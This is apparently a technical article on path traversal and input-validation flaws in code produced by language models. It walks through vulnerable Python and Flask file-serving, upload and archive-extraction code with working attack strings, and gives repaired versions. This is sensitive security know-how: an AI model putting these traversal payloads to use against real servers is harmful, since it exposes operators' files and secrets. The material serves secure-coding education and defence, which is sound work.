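# Input Validation and Path Traversal in Code Written by Language Models: Common Failures and Prompt Instructions That Reduce Them

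## Input checks, file paths and what an attacker gains when they fail

Input validation is the part of a program that tests data arriving from outside and refuses whatever the program cannot safely handle. Many programs use such data to build file paths. If the test is missing or wrong, an outsider may reach files that the programmer never meant to expose. This is called path traversal or directory traversal. The mistake is much older than language models. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, has listed it since 2006. Language models also make it when they write code, usually in response to requests that have nothing to do with security.

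Such a request is a prompt, the text that a user gives a model. One of the 500 prompts in *Broken by Default* (2026), a study of security flaws in code from seven models, is a request for a C function that reads some integers and returns them in an array. A system prompt is text that an application's operator writes in advance and the application sends with each request. In that study, the system prompt included an instruction to produce complete, runnable code and no commentary. A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to open files, edit them and run commands in a project by itself. A rules file in the project's repository contains standing instructions that the agent reads before it works.

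Most people judge the resulting code with a functional test, which runs the program on ordinary input and checks for the expected output. A file server passes if it returns `report.pdf` when asked for it, regardless of how it would handle a malicious file name.

### One filename, three operations

Untrusted input is any data that someone outside the program can choose. Text typed into a form is the obvious example, but *CWE-20*, MITRE's catalogue entry on input validation, also lists cookies, request headers, parts of a URL, environment variables, e-mail, database contents, files and file names. The less obvious inputs cause trouble because programmers assume that nobody can change them. MITRE notes that many web programmers assume this about cookies and hidden form fields, though an attacker can alter both with a proxy or a custom program.

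An attacker can also control the name of an uploaded file. A browser normally copies the name from the user's disk, but the server receives it as text in the request, and anyone who writes the request by hand can put any name there. Whoever makes a zip archive can likewise choose the names of the files inside it.

Suppose a web application stores profile pictures in `/home/myapp/`. This is its base directory, the directory where the program is meant to read or write files. Someone uploads a picture named `../photo.png`, where the two dots stand for the parent directory.

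Validation checks the name against a rule and rejects any name that breaks the rule. If the rule allows only letters, digits and a single dot, this name fails because of the slash and the extra dots, so the program reports an error and stores nothing.

Sanitisation changes the file name to make it harmless. The program strips the `../` and saves the picture as `photo.png`. The upload succeeds, but under a name the user did not choose, and it may overwrite another user's `photo.png`. In MITRE's example, deleting the apostrophe from the surname O'Reilly lowers the risk that the name will interfere with a database command, but the program then records the wrong name.

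Path resolution turns the name into its final absolute form, here `/home/photo.png`. A program that only resolves the path before opening it is as exposed as one that doesn't resolve it. Protection requires a containment check, which tests whether the resolved path lies inside the base directory. There are several ways to get this check wrong.

MITRE notes that some writers use "input validation" to include filtering, escaping and path resolution, while others mean only "checking if an input conforms to expectations without changing it". MITRE officially uses the narrow definition, but its advice under the heading "Input Validation" is to reject input that breaks the rules *or* transform it into something that obeys them. So a programmer who asks for code that "validates the filename" hasn't said whether the code should reject a bad name or clean it up.

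### How a path resolves

Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, searched public code on GitHub for one vulnerable way of writing a small file server in JavaScript. In their example the server's base directory is `/home/myapp/`, and a visitor asks for `../../etc/passwd`. The server puts the two together:

`/home/myapp/../../etc/passwd`

Resolution then works from left to right.

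1. The path starts in `/home/myapp`.
2. The first `..` moves up to `/home`.
3. The second `..` moves up to `/`, the root of the whole file system.
4. The remaining part, `etc/passwd`, leads down from there to `/etc/passwd`.

The joining function in this server concatenates the two parts, normalises the result and returns `/etc/passwd`, with no dots left in the path. Other programs only concatenate the two strings, and the operating system resolves the dots when it opens the file, but the visitor gets the same file either way.

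An attacker does not need to know how deep the base directory is. The parent of the root directory is the root itself, so extra `..` segments have no effect, and the attacker can send more than enough. Akhoundali and colleagues used five in a sample request.

MITRE's *CWE-22*, the entry on path traversal, distinguishes relative traversal, which climbs directories with `..`, from absolute traversal, in which the attacker supplies a complete path such as `/etc/passwd` and needs no dots. Absolute traversal works when the program uses the supplied path unchanged, and also with some joining functions that discard the base directory when the second part is already absolute.

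A symbolic link is a directory entry that points to another location, so the text of a path may not show where the file is. If `/home/myapp/shared` is a link to `/var/data`, a function that only cleans up the text of the path will return a location inside the base directory, even though the file is in `/var/data`. Functions such as `realpath()` in C follow the link and return the true location.

### What a successful traversal allows

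The damage depends on whether the program reads from or writes to the path, and on what the operating system allows the program's account to access, so MITRE advises running programs with the lowest privileges they need.

The traditional demonstration of a file-reading attack uses `/etc/passwd`, which exists on practically every Unix-like system and which every account can read. On a modern system it lists the user accounts but no longer holds the passwords, so exposing it does limited harm. Akhoundali and colleagues point to a worse target, `/proc/self/environ`, a special Linux file that contains the running program's environment variables. Developers commonly keep database passwords and access keys for other services in these variables. An attacker who reads them may be able to log in to the database directly, without exploiting a second flaw. MITRE adds that if a readable file contains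 scrambled passwords, an attacker can copy it and try to guess them by brute force.

An attacker can also crash the server by requesting the special file `/dev/urandom`, which supplies random bytes without end. The servers that Akhoundali and colleagues studied load a whole file into memory before sending it, so a single request for this file can use up the memory.

Path traversal is generally worse when it lets an attacker write files rather than only read them. One of MITRE's examples is a Java program that takes the name of an uploaded file from the request, appends it to the upload directory and writes the contents there. The attacker controls both the file's contents and its location. If the uploaded file replaces a program or library that the system later runs, the attacker's code runs with it. If the program can append to a password file, the attacker can add an account and log in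 normally. Cruder attacks overwrite or delete files that the application needs, which can stop it working or, if the files belong to the login system, lock out its users.

Attackers exploit path traversal in practice. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it sixth, based on 39,080 CVE records, each describing one publicly reported vulnerability. Ten path traversal records also appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, and only five of the 25 weaknesses have more.

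### CWE-20 and CWE-22

The numbers come from MITRE's catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and studies of generated code use them constantly. CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", covers a program that receives input and fails to check, or checks wrongly, that the input has the properties needed to process it safely and correctly. CWE-22 is path traversal. It covers a program that builds a path from external input, intends the path to stay under a restricted directory, and does not neutralise the elements that make it resolve somewhere else. (These definitions are from version 4.20 of April 2026. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0, which chiefly restructures the catalogue's data format, on October 28.)

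CWE-20 covers much more than file handling. MITRE's first example is an online shop that lets a customer order a negative quantity and then credits the customer's account.

MITRE's catalogue has four levels of abstraction, which run from pillar through class and base to variant. CWE-20 is a class. CWE-22 is not a subtype of it but a base weakness under a different class, CWE-706, which concerns names that resolve to the wrong thing. MITRE links the two causally, recording that CWE-20 "can precede" CWE-22, since a missing input check can allow path traversal.

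A flaw nicknamed Probllama, which MITRE cites under both entries, shows how missing validation can lead to path traversal. A tool for managing language models accepted a digest, a string that identifies a file's contents, from an untrusted server without checking its format, so an attacker could supply `../` segments instead. MITRE also lists encoding errors as a possible first step toward traversal, so a traversal does not prove that nobody tried to validate the input.

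### Why MITRE discourages the CWE-20 label

Every entry in the catalogue has a recommendation on its use for real vulnerabilities. CWE-20 is rated "Discouraged", which MITRE defines to mean that people should not apply the number to real vulnerabilities.

The main complaint about the label "improper input validation" is that it is vague. MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022) describes reports that gave only that phrase for the flaw. When analysts traced the chains of causes, they found memory errors, injection flaws and other weaknesses. People also apply the label to faulty sanitisation, where the program tries to transform the input but does it badly. Under MITRE's narrow definition, that is a different mistake. MITRE calls the label "not useful for trend analysis".

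CWE-20's own ranking illustrates the problem. It fell from 12th place to 18th in 2025, but much of that fall could come from changes in how vulnerabilities are labelled and counted rather than from better input validation. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) explains that the team had stopped converting specific labels into a simplified set of 130, a step that used to credit some abstract entries with their children's cases. Organisations that report vulnerabilities may also be choosing more precise labels.

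Studies of generated code face the same difficulty, because many of them count weaknesses by static analysis, the search of source code for suspected flaws without running it. A common tool is CodeQL, from the code-hosting company GitHub. It runs a set of queries, each of which looks for one pattern and is tagged with one or more CWE numbers. GitHub's JavaScript queries for CWE-20 include ones for badly written hostname patterns, wrong tests of how a string ends, and incomplete escaping of special characters. These are different faults, and the last is a sanitisation error. Some queries have two numbers. GitHub's *Incomplete URL scheme check*, for example, is tagged with both CWE-20 and CWE-184, the number for an incomplete blocklist. One flaw can therefore count twice, depending on how a study tallies the tags.

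In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) gave five models ten half-written programs to complete, each built around a particular weakness. None of the programs targeted CWE-20, but it still appeared in the results. It also appeared in code that the researchers had tried to make safer, often as a side effect of the validation or sanitisation that the model had added.

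That result may mean that asking for checks sometimes makes code worse, but it could also come from how CodeQL detects weaknesses. Several of its queries flag incomplete checks and report nothing when a program has no check at all. If a model adds a mediocre check to such a program, the CWE-20 count can go up while the program becomes slightly safer or stays the same. A change in the CWE-20 count therefore means little without knowing which queries produced it.

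CWE-22 is easier to interpret because it names one event that a tester can try to cause. An exploit test runs the program and attacks it to see whether the attack succeeds. Akhoundali and colleagues put a file of random characters, named `flag.txt`, in the root directory of an isolated test machine, outside the directory that the server was supposed to serve. They then requested the file with a series of traversal paths. If a response contained the random characters, the server was vulnerable.

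## Unsafe file path handling: the patterns and their repairs

Suppose someone asks a model for a Python endpoint (a web address that a program answers) that returns a file by name. A request for `/download?name=report.pdf` should return `/srv/files/report.pdf`. The examples below use Flask, a common Python web framework. They all pass a functional test with `report.pdf`, and each is more convincing than the last.

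Researchers have documented models writing two of the faulty versions, the unchecked join and the check that covers only the file extension. The others are known programming errors, some of which have led to published vulnerabilities, and anyone reviewing generated code should look for them too.

### Joining the raw name

```python
BASE = "/srv/files"

@app.get("/download")
def download():
    name = request.args["name"]
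    return send_file(BASE + "/" + name)
```

The name `../../etc/passwd` leads outside `BASE` in this version, because nothing compares the resulting path with `BASE`. `send_file` doesn't make that comparison, even though its job is to serve files. The function comes from Werkzeug, the library underneath Flask, and Werkzeug's *Utilities* warns developers never to give it a path that came from a user.

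Models write this version readily. When Akhoundali and colleagues asked chatbots for the JavaScript equivalent, 76 of the 80 resulting programs were open to traversal. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) attributes 79% of the path traversal flaws in its sample of generated code to insufficient sanitisation of outside input. Some of the programs had no check at all, and others checked only the extension, roughly like this:

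```python
if not name.endswith(".pdf"):
    abort(400)
```

This check restricts the type of file an attacker can read but not its location, so `../private/contract.pdf` still works. A reviewer can miss the flaw because the check rejects `../../etc/passwd`, the first thing most people would try.

### Removing or rejecting the dots

A programmer who knows about `../` may delete it:

```python
name = name.replace("../", "")
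return send_file(BASE + "/" + name)
```

Here the attacker sends `....//....//etc/passwd`. Python's `replace` goes through the string once and does not search the result again. It deletes the `../` in the middle of each `....//`, and the characters on either side join to form a new `../`. The path becomes `../../etc/passwd`.

Repeating the deletion until no `../` is left fixes that problem, but deletion can also create an absolute path. A check that rejects names with a leading slash accepts `..//etc/passwd`, and the deletion then turns it into `/etc/passwd`.

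It is better to reject the name than to repair it:

```python
if ".." in name:
    abort(400)
return send_file(os.path.join(BASE, name))
```

This code would stop the attacks so far if it used plain concatenation, but it uses `os.path.join`, the standard Python function for combining paths. An attacker can supply the name `/etc/passwd`, which contains no dots. According to Python's *os.path* documentation, `join` ignores everything before an absolute segment, so `os.path.join("/srv/files", "/etc/passwd")` returns `/etc/passwd`. Ronacher (2010) warned about this behaviour in upload code, where it lets an attacker overwrite files and possibly inject code.

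Whether the two-dot test is enough depends on the language. Akhoundali and colleagues had GPT-4 add this test to the vulnerable JavaScript servers they found. They considered comparing the requested path with the public directory, but an automated tool could not easily identify that directory. In those servers the two-dot test is enough even for absolute names, because JavaScript's `path.join` keeps the base directory in front of a name that starts with a slash. In Python, the same test lets absolute names through.

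It also rejects harmless names such as `minutes..final.pdf`. Testing whether any segment between slashes is exactly `..` avoids this.

### Decoding after the check

URLs can represent a character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. `%2e` is a dot, `%2f` is a slash and `%25` is the percent sign itself. The next version handles absolute names and `..` segments, and then decodes:

```python
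if name.startswith("/") or ".." in name.split("/"):
    abort(400)
path = os.path.join(BASE, unquote(name))
return send_file(path)
```

Flask has already decoded the name once before this code runs, so `unquote` decodes it a second time. An attacker can exploit that by encoding the dots twice:

1. The request contains `%252e%252e/%252e%252e/etc/passwd`.
2. Flask turns each `%25` into a percent sign, which gives `%2e%2e/%2e%2e/etc/passwd`.
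3. The check finds no leading slash and no `..` segment, so it accepts the name.
4. `unquote` produces `../../etc/passwd`.

A programmer might add the extra decoding call because a file with a space in its name would not open, or because the code was written for a lower-level server that leaves the path encoded. A single layer of encoding is enough for the attack to work on such a server.

Attackers seldom need to percent-encode `../` when the code has no check. Akhoundali and colleagues exploited 1,756 projects, 1,749 of them with a plain series of `../` and only five with a percent-encoded one. Encoding matters more once the code has a filter. The code should decode the name exactly once, before the check, and never change it afterwards.

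### Comparing paths as strings

Filters that look for bad characters have to anticipate every trick. A containment check tests the final path instead, and many programmers write it like this:

```python
path = os.path.abspath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
if not path.startswith(BASE):
    abort(404)
return send_file(path)
```

`abspath` resolves the `..` segments, so the test rejects `/etc/passwd` however the attacker writes it. But `../files-private/salaries.csv` becomes `/srv/files-private/salaries.csv`, which passes because it starts with `/srv/files` and the test compares characters rather than whole directory names. Comparing with `/srv/files/`, including the final slash, would fix this.

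Python's `os.path.commonprefix` invites the same mistake. It compares paths character by character and returns the longest prefix they share, so for `/usr/lib` and `/usr/local/lib` it returns `/usr/l`, which may not be a directory. `os.path.commonpath` compares whole segments and returns `/usr`. Larson (2026), in *Deprecate confusing APIs like os.path.commonprefix()*, traces `commonprefix` back to February 1991 and notes that it has caused security problems even in programs meant to prevent them.

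One such program is pip, the standard installer for Python packages. Before unpacking a file from a package, pip used `commonprefix` to check that the file would land inside the installation directory. openSUSE's *CVE 2026 1703.patch* fixes the check by replacing that one function name with `commonpath`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1703* (2026), a malicious package could reach only paths that share the installation directory's prefix, and in typical situations it could not overwrite executable files.

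The error keeps recurring. A copy of Larson's article on longform.social describes an earlier case that the security firm Cure53 found in a 2013 audit of SecureDrop, a system news organisations use to receive documents from whistleblowers. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2440*, an advisory for the package dbt-common, cites the pip flaw as similar. The 3.15 edition of Python's *os.path* documentation marks `commonprefix` as deprecated, citing how easily it leads to path traversal.

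None of these cases involved code known to come from a model. But if experienced programmers made this mistake in security checks that other people reviewed, it is worth looking for in generated code.

A more modern version compares whole segments and still fails:

```python
path = Path(BASE) / name
if not path.is_relative_to(BASE):
    abort(404)
```

The `is_relative_to` method in `pathlib`, Python's newer path library, does not catch `../../etc/passwd` unless the code resolves the path first. According to Python's documentation, the method works on the text of the path and gives `..` no special treatment. It therefore returns true when checking `/srv/files/../../etc/passwd` against `/srv/files`, because the path begins with the segments `srv` and `files`.

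### Ignoring symbolic links

```python
path = os.path.abspath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
if os.path.commonpath([BASE, path]) != BASE:
    abort(404)
return send_file(path)
```

This check compares the path strings correctly, but `abspath` doesn't resolve symbolic links, so `shared/payroll.csv` passes even if `shared` links to a directory outside the base.

Cleaning up the text of a path can also change which file it refers to. Suppose `/srv/files/latest` is a link to `/var/releases/42`, and the requested name is `latest/../config.ini`. Text normalisation removes `latest/..` and gives `/srv/files/config.ini`. But a Unix system given the original path follows the link before moving up a directory, so it opens `/var/releases/config.ini`. A program that checks the cleaned path but opens the original has therefore checked a different file.

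How serious this is depends on who can create links in the base directory. If only an administrator can, the link may be deliberate, and a text-only check is defensible. If users can upload archives or run their own code on the machine, an attacker may be able to plant a link. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, gives both as ways outsiders still get access to a file system, though few computers now have many human users.

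### Forgetting about Windows

```python
if os.path.isabs(name) or ".." in name.split("/"):
    abort(400)
return send_file(os.path.join(BASE, name))
```

On Linux this test handles dots and absolute names properly. On Windows, with a base of `C:\srv\files`, several names get past it:

- `..\..\secrets.txt` uses backslashes, which Windows treats as separators. Splitting on forward slashes leaves one long segment that is not equal to `..`.
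- `\secrets.txt` starts at the top of the current drive. Since Python 3.13, `isabs` has returned false for such a path on Windows, but `join` still discards the folders and returns `C:\secrets.txt`.
- `D:customers.csv` has a drive letter but no slash, so `isabs` returns false. Because the drive is different, `join` discards the whole base.

Windows also reserves certain names, such as `NUL` and `COM1`, for devices, and a program that tries to read one may hang. These names are hard to block completely. Werkzeug began blocking them in version 3.1.4, then extended the rule in 3.1.5 to more names and to names with extensions or trailing spaces, and in 3.1.6 to paths with several segments.

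A prompt rarely specifies the operating system, and a programmer may test on Linux and deploy on Windows. A path check can also fail by rejecting legitimate requests. Akhoundali and colleagues considered rejecting any request whose path changes under normalisation, but on Windows, JavaScript's normalisation turns forward slashes into backslashes, so the server would have refused ordinary requests.

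### The containment check

The repaired endpoint decodes once, resolves the path, compares it with the base by segments, and only then opens the file:

```python
BASE = Path("/srv/files").resolve(strict=True)

@app.get("/download")
def download():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")      # Flask has decoded it
    try:
        path = (BASE / name).resolve(strict=True)
    except (OSError, RuntimeError, ValueError):
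        abort(404)
    if not path.is_relative_to(BASE) or not path.is_file():
        abort(404)
    return send_file(path)
```

`resolve` follows symbolic links and removes `..`. If `name` is an absolute path, `BASE / name` still discards the base, but this no longer matters because the check applies to the resulting path. The check also covers backslashes and drive letters, which `pathlib` interprets by the rules of the operating system it runs on.

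The code needs to resolve the base directory too. If `/srv/files` is a link to `/mnt/disk2/files`, every resolved file path begins with `/mnt/disk2`, and a check against the unresolved base rejects every legitimate request. That is safe, but a developer who sees all downloads fail may well delete the check.

By default, `resolve` accepts a path that doesn't exist, resolving as much as it can and appending the rest unchecked. With `strict=True` it raises an error if the path doesn't exist, which suits a download because the file has to exist anyway. `RuntimeError` is in the list because Python versions before 3.13 raise it when links form a loop. `is_file` then excludes directories and special files. On Windows, the program should also reject names for which `os.path.isreserved`, available since Python 3.13, returns true. Python's documentation calls this function an approximation because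 the rules change between Windows releases.

Any error has to end in refusal, which programmers call failing closed. This is easy to get wrong with `commonpath`, which raises a `ValueError` when two paths are on different drives:

```python
try:
    if os.path.commonpath([BASE, path]) != BASE:
        abort(404)
except ValueError:
    pass
return send_file(path)
```

On Windows, a name on drive `D:` triggers the error, but the code ignores it and sends the file. The exception handler, presumably added to make the program more robust, lets through a request that the check should stop.

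A refusal should not reveal which files exist, so the repaired endpoint returns the same 404 for a missing file and for one outside the base. It also does not repeat the requested name. When Akhoundali and colleagues simply asked chatbots to fix the traversal, some of the patches introduced a different vulnerability by displaying the requested path in the response. If the browser treats that response as a web page, an attacker can put a script in the path and have it run in a victim's browser.

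Strict resolution fails for a new file because the target does not exist yet. The program can instead resolve the parent directory strictly, check that it is inside the base, and add a final name that contains no separators. Opening the file in Python's `"x"` mode fails if anything already has that name. Python 3.15 adds an `ALL_BUT_LAST` option to `os.path.realpath` that allows the last segment to be missing but raises every other error.

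### Letting Werkzeug do it

Flask users do not have to write most of this. The body of the endpoint can be one line:

```python
return send_from_directory(BASE, request.args["name"])
```

The function joins the paths with Werkzeug's `safe_join`, which rejects any name that would resolve outside the base directory. It returns a 404 if the result is not an ordinary file. The base directory must never come from the client.

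`safe_join` checks only the text of the path, so it does not detect symbolic links. Werkzeug's maintainers leave it to the application to ensure that the directory's contents are trustworthy. The resolved check therefore suits a directory where outsiders may have created links, and the one-line version is enough if only trusted people add files. On Windows, `safe_join` rejects backslashes and device names but allows names such as `report.pdf:notes`, which refer to a second data stream attached to the same file.

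Code that calls `safe_join` directly must check for `None`, which the function returns when it refuses a path. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools and data, has a Python library with its own `safe_join`. According to Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, this version raises an error when the *resolved* path leaves the base. Reviewers of generated code should check the import line to see which one it uses.

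Werkzeug's `secure_filename` sanitises a filename before a program saves a file under it. It turns `../../../etc/passwd` into `etc_passwd`. It converts accented letters to plain ones where it can, keeps only unaccented letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores, and strips dots and underscores from both ends.

These rules prevent traversal but discard information. They strip the two Chinese characters and then the leading dot from `报告.pdf`, leaving `pdf`. Every other PDF with an entirely Chinese name also becomes `pdf`, so a second upload may overwrite the first. A name with no permitted characters becomes an empty string. According to an older edition of Werkzeug's documentation, the caller is responsible for keeping names unique and for generating a random name when the result is empty.

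`secure_filename` is also a poor choice for the download endpoint if the base directory has subdirectories. It changes `2025/report.pdf` to `2025_report.pdf`, which probably does not exist. A developer who notices this might check the sanitised name but open the original, which restores the vulnerability.

### Storing files under generated names

For uploads there is a simpler design. The program stores each file under a random name that it generates itself and keeps the user's name in a database, purely as text to display:

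```python
record = files.get(file_id)          # database lookup
if record is None:
    abort(404)
return send_file(BASE / record.stored_name,
                 download_name=record.original_name)
```

The user's input selects a database record and never becomes part of a path, so any dots, slashes, encodings or drive letters in it are harmless. Chinese file names are preserved, and two users can both upload `photo.png`. The lookup is essential because a shortcut such as `BASE / f"{file_id}.bin"` puts untrusted input back into the path and lets an attacker reach any `.bin` file on the machine.

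With this design, the program must still check that a record belongs to the person requesting it. Otherwise, anyone who learns an identifier can download the file. The design also doesn't suit files that must keep their real names, such as a website's static files or files in a project folder that refer to each other by path. For those, the program needs a containment check.

### Extracting archives

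Suppose that users of the same application can also upload a tar file, a common Unix archive format, and that the program unpacks it into the base directory:

```python
with tarfile.open(upload) as tar:
    tar.extractall(BASE)
```

On Python 3.13 and earlier, an entry named `../../home/app/.ssh/authorized_keys` defeats this code. That file lists the keys accepted for logging in to the account, so if the program has permission to write there, the attacker can add a key and log in.

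Extracting a tar file can write outside the target directory even if the program first checks every name for `..`, because the archive can contain symbolic links. An attacker can make the first entry a link called `docs` that points to `/etc` and the second a file called `docs/hosts`. Neither name contains `..` or begins with a slash. The program creates the link when it extracts the first entry, then follows it when it extracts the second and writes the file to `/etc/hosts`.

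Python 3.12 introduced extraction filters for this reason, and some older versions received them in security updates. A filter examines each entry immediately before extraction, when earlier entries are already on disk. According to Python's *tarfile* documentation, there are three built-in ones:

| Entry in the archive | `fully_trusted` | `tar` | `data` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that starts with a slash | Writes to that absolute path | Removes the slash, writes inside | Removes the slash, writes inside |
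| Path that leads outside, through `..` or a link | Writes outside | Refuses | Refuses |
| Link that points outside | Creates it | Creates it | Refuses |
| Device file or pipe | Creates it | Creates it | Refuses |

The default filter has been `data` since Python 3.14. Before that it was equivalent to `fully_trusted`, so the two lines above are much safer on 3.14 and later than on earlier versions. Writing `filter="data"` explicitly applies the safer filter on every version that supports it. On older versions without filters, the call fails instead of extracting unsafely.

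Python's general unpacking function, `shutil.unpack_archive`, does not accept the `filter` argument for zip files, according to *gh-102950*, the change that brought filters to Python 3.9. A developer may write `filter="data"`, find that zip uploads fail, and delete the argument for both formats. On an older Python this leaves tar files unprotected.

The filters have had vulnerabilities too. According to Python's release notes, the `data` filter now normalises the targets of symbolic links to prevent traversal, which fixes CVE-2025-4138. To fix CVE-2025-4517, the developers added a mode to `realpath` that accepts missing files but does not ignore other errors. How much the right filter helps therefore depends on whether the installed Python is up to date.

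Even a fully patched filter does not make a hostile archive safe to extract. Python's maintainers tell users never to extract an untrusted archive without inspecting it first, since the filters do not stop one that fills the disk. They suggest using a new temporary directory for each extraction, so that no existing links are in the way and cleaning up is easy. They also recommend limiting the number and size of files, allowing only listed characters in file names, and refusing symbolic links if the program does not need them. Cleaning up matters because when a filter rejects an entry partway through, the files already extracted stay on disk. If the module's `errorlevel` is set to 0, Python skips the rejected entry and continues extracting.

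### The gap between checking and opening

The repaired endpoint resolves a path, checks it and opens it, in that order. An attacker who can change the base directory may be able to act between the last two steps:

1. The attacker requests `docs/hosts`, where `docs` is an ordinary directory containing a harmless file.
2. The program resolves the path to `/srv/files/docs/hosts` and accepts it.
3. The attacker replaces `docs` with a symbolic link to `/etc`.
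4. `send_file` opens `/srv/files/docs/hosts`, follows the new link and returns `/etc/hosts`.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The attacker has to hit a very short interval but can usually try many times. Someone who can only send requests, and cannot create links or rename directories on the server, cannot exploit the race. Python's tar filters have the same limit, and the `tarfile` documentation excludes attackers who tamper with the destination during extraction.

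A better check cannot close the gap, because the path can change after any check. The program has to combine checking and opening in one operation. Go, a programming language from Google, has offered this since version 1.24:

```go
f, err := os.OpenInRoot("/srv/files", name)
```

The function is part of Go's `os.Root` feature. On Unix, as Neil explains, Go holds the base directory open and opens files relative to it with the `openat` family of system calls. `os.Root` allows `..` and symbolic links as long as they stay inside the directory, and returns an error if any part of the path leads out. Go's original proposal compares this to the Linux call `openat2`, which has a flag that makes the operating system itself reject any path that leaves the directory.

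`os.Root` has limits too. It does not stop a path from entering a bind mount, which makes one directory appear inside another. Neil reasons that only an administrator can create a bind mount, and `os.Root` defends against what ordinary users can do. According to comments in Go's source code, `os.Root` also does not block device files or the special files under `/proc`, and it refuses every symbolic link with an absolute target. When Go code runs on Node.js, the system calls that `os.Root` needs are missing, so the race remains.

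The Python endpoint can avoid the race if nobody untrusted can create links or rename directories under `/srv/files`. In Go, Neil recommends `os.Root` for almost any code that joins a fixed directory to a name from outside. The exception is a command-line program that writes its output wherever the user asks. The person running the program chooses the path, so the path is not untrusted input, and a containment check would only restrict where they can write.

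## Missing checks on format, type, size and uploaded content

A containment check keeps an uploaded file in the right directory, but the file may still be the wrong type or too large. Suppose a print shop asks a model for a Flask endpoint that takes print jobs. The form has four fields: `document`, which must be a PDF under 5 MB; `copies`, from 1 to 20; `reference`, an order number such as `AB-1234`; and `customer`, a name. The endpoint saves each file under a random name, so path traversal is not a concern.

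### Testing only for presence

```python
@app.post("/jobs")
def create_job():
    file = request.files.get("document")
    if file is None:
        abort(400)
    file.save(UPLOADS / secrets.token_hex(16))
    return "Received", 201
```

This code tests only whether the request contains a field called `document`. A browser that submits the form with no file selected still sends that field, with an empty filename and no contents, so the endpoint stores an empty file and reports success.

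Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues show the same mistake in Go code written by DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B, an open reasoning model. The handler returns an error if the upload field is missing or a disk operation fails, and otherwise saves any file it receives. It never checks that the file is a PDF, and "pdf" appears only in the names of the function and the field.

### Types, ranges and lengths

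Everything in a web form arrives as text, including `copies`. MITRE advises converting a value to its proper type before checking its range. If the program skips the conversion, it compares text character by character, and in Python `"1000" <= "20"` is true because `1` comes before `2`.

Conversion alone still accepts `-5`, so the range needs a lower end as well as an upper one. The wording of the range test matters too, if the model has used `float` instead of `int`:

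```python
copies = float(request.form["copies"])
if copies < 1 or copies > 20:
    abort(400)
```

Python's `float()` converts the text `nan` to a value meaning "not a number". Every ordering comparison with that value is false, so the test `if copies < 1 or copies > 20` doesn't reject it. Writing `if not 1 <= copies <= 20` does, because it accepts only values in the range. MITRE recommends this approach, called an allowlist, over checking for known bad values.

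A limit can also be present but too wide, which a reviewer who only looks for a range check would miss. In one case from *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to make the loading of stored data safe. The agent restricted which kinds of object the program would load, but it left the limit on integers at 2^63. The reference solution used 2^31, which is about four billion times smaller.

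MITRE's list of things to check also includes length, missing or extra fields, consistency between related fields, and compliance with business rules. It gives the example of "boat", which contains only permitted characters but is wrong in a field for colours. MITRE also advises validating data after the program has combined it from several sources. For example, a print order for 20 copies is acceptable, and a 3,000-page PDF may be too, but printing 20 copies of that PDF would take 60,000 pages.

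### Checks that run only in the browser

```html
<input type="file" name="document" accept=".pdf" required>
<input type="number" name="copies" min="1" max="20" required>
```

If a model writes the web page along with the endpoint, these attributes can make the form look finished, because someone who tries to order 500 copies gets an error message. But an attacker can bypass the page and submit any file and any number with one line of curl, a standard command-line program for sending web requests. Even ordinary users can usually get around the `accept` attribute by switching the file dialog to show all files.

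MITRE lists relying on browser checks alone as CWE-602 and tells developers to repeat every browser check on the server. Browser checks are still worth keeping because they give honest users immediate feedback and make attacks easier to spot. If a form doesn't allow an order of 500 copies, for example, a request for that many probably came from someone who bypassed the form.

### File names, headers and first bytes

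```python
if not file.filename.lower().endswith(".pdf"):
    abort(415)
if file.mimetype != "application/pdf":
    abort(415)
```

The sender controls both values, so these are not two independent tests. The second value comes from the Content-Type header sent with the file. Browsers usually derive it from the extension, so it adds little even when the sender is honest. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, advises against trusting the header, according to the security vendor OPSWAT's *Mastering File Upload Security with OWASP*.

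The extension test catches accidental uploads of the wrong file type if it checks the end of the filename. A test such as `".pdf" in file.filename` also accepts `invoice.pdf.html`. *Security of LLM-generated Code* warns about this kind of bypass. None of the upload code in its sample of older models checked the file contents.

Many upload programs don't even check the file extension. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, collected code for common tasks from nine open-weight models. Of the upload programs, 41% checked the extension and 41% limited the file size. Rashidi counted these checks by searching the code for typical phrases, so the count may have missed valid checks written in unusual ways.

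A better test reads the start of the file, where a PDF has a fixed marker:

```python
if file.stream.read(5) != b"%PDF-":
    abort(415)
file.stream.seek(0)
```

The last line returns to the beginning of the file. Without it, `save` would leave out the first five bytes, and a functional test that checks only for the success message would not detect the missing bytes.

These five bytes, often called magic bytes, prove very little about the rest of the file. An attacker can type `%PDF-` at the top of a web page. A file can also be valid in two formats at once. *Security for Legal SaaS*, a guide for developers of legal software, mentions files that are both PDFs and zip archives, and others that are both JPEG images and JavaScript programs. Even a genuine PDF can exploit a bug in the program that opens it. The test can also reject real PDFs, since some have stray bytes before the marker, which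 many PDF readers tolerate.

Opening the file with a PDF library gives stronger evidence that it is a PDF, because the library has to parse the whole structure. This also exposes the library to a hostile file, so the step should run in a separate process with time and memory limits. A malware scanner can then check the file for known attacks.

Recent models still skip these steps. For *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), the compliance company Vanta asked three Claude models for an upload handler without mentioning security. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both handled the file name safely, but neither checked the file's contents or provided for malware scanning. Vanta generated each handler only once, so the result is weak evidence of how often models omit these steps.

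### Measuring the file too late

```python
data = file.read()
if len(data) >= 5 * 1024 * 1024:
    abort(413)
```

The comparison is correct, but it runs too late. By then, Flask has received the whole upload, storing it in a temporary file if it is large, and `read()` has copied all of it into memory. A 10 GB upload can fill the disk or the memory before the program reaches the second line.

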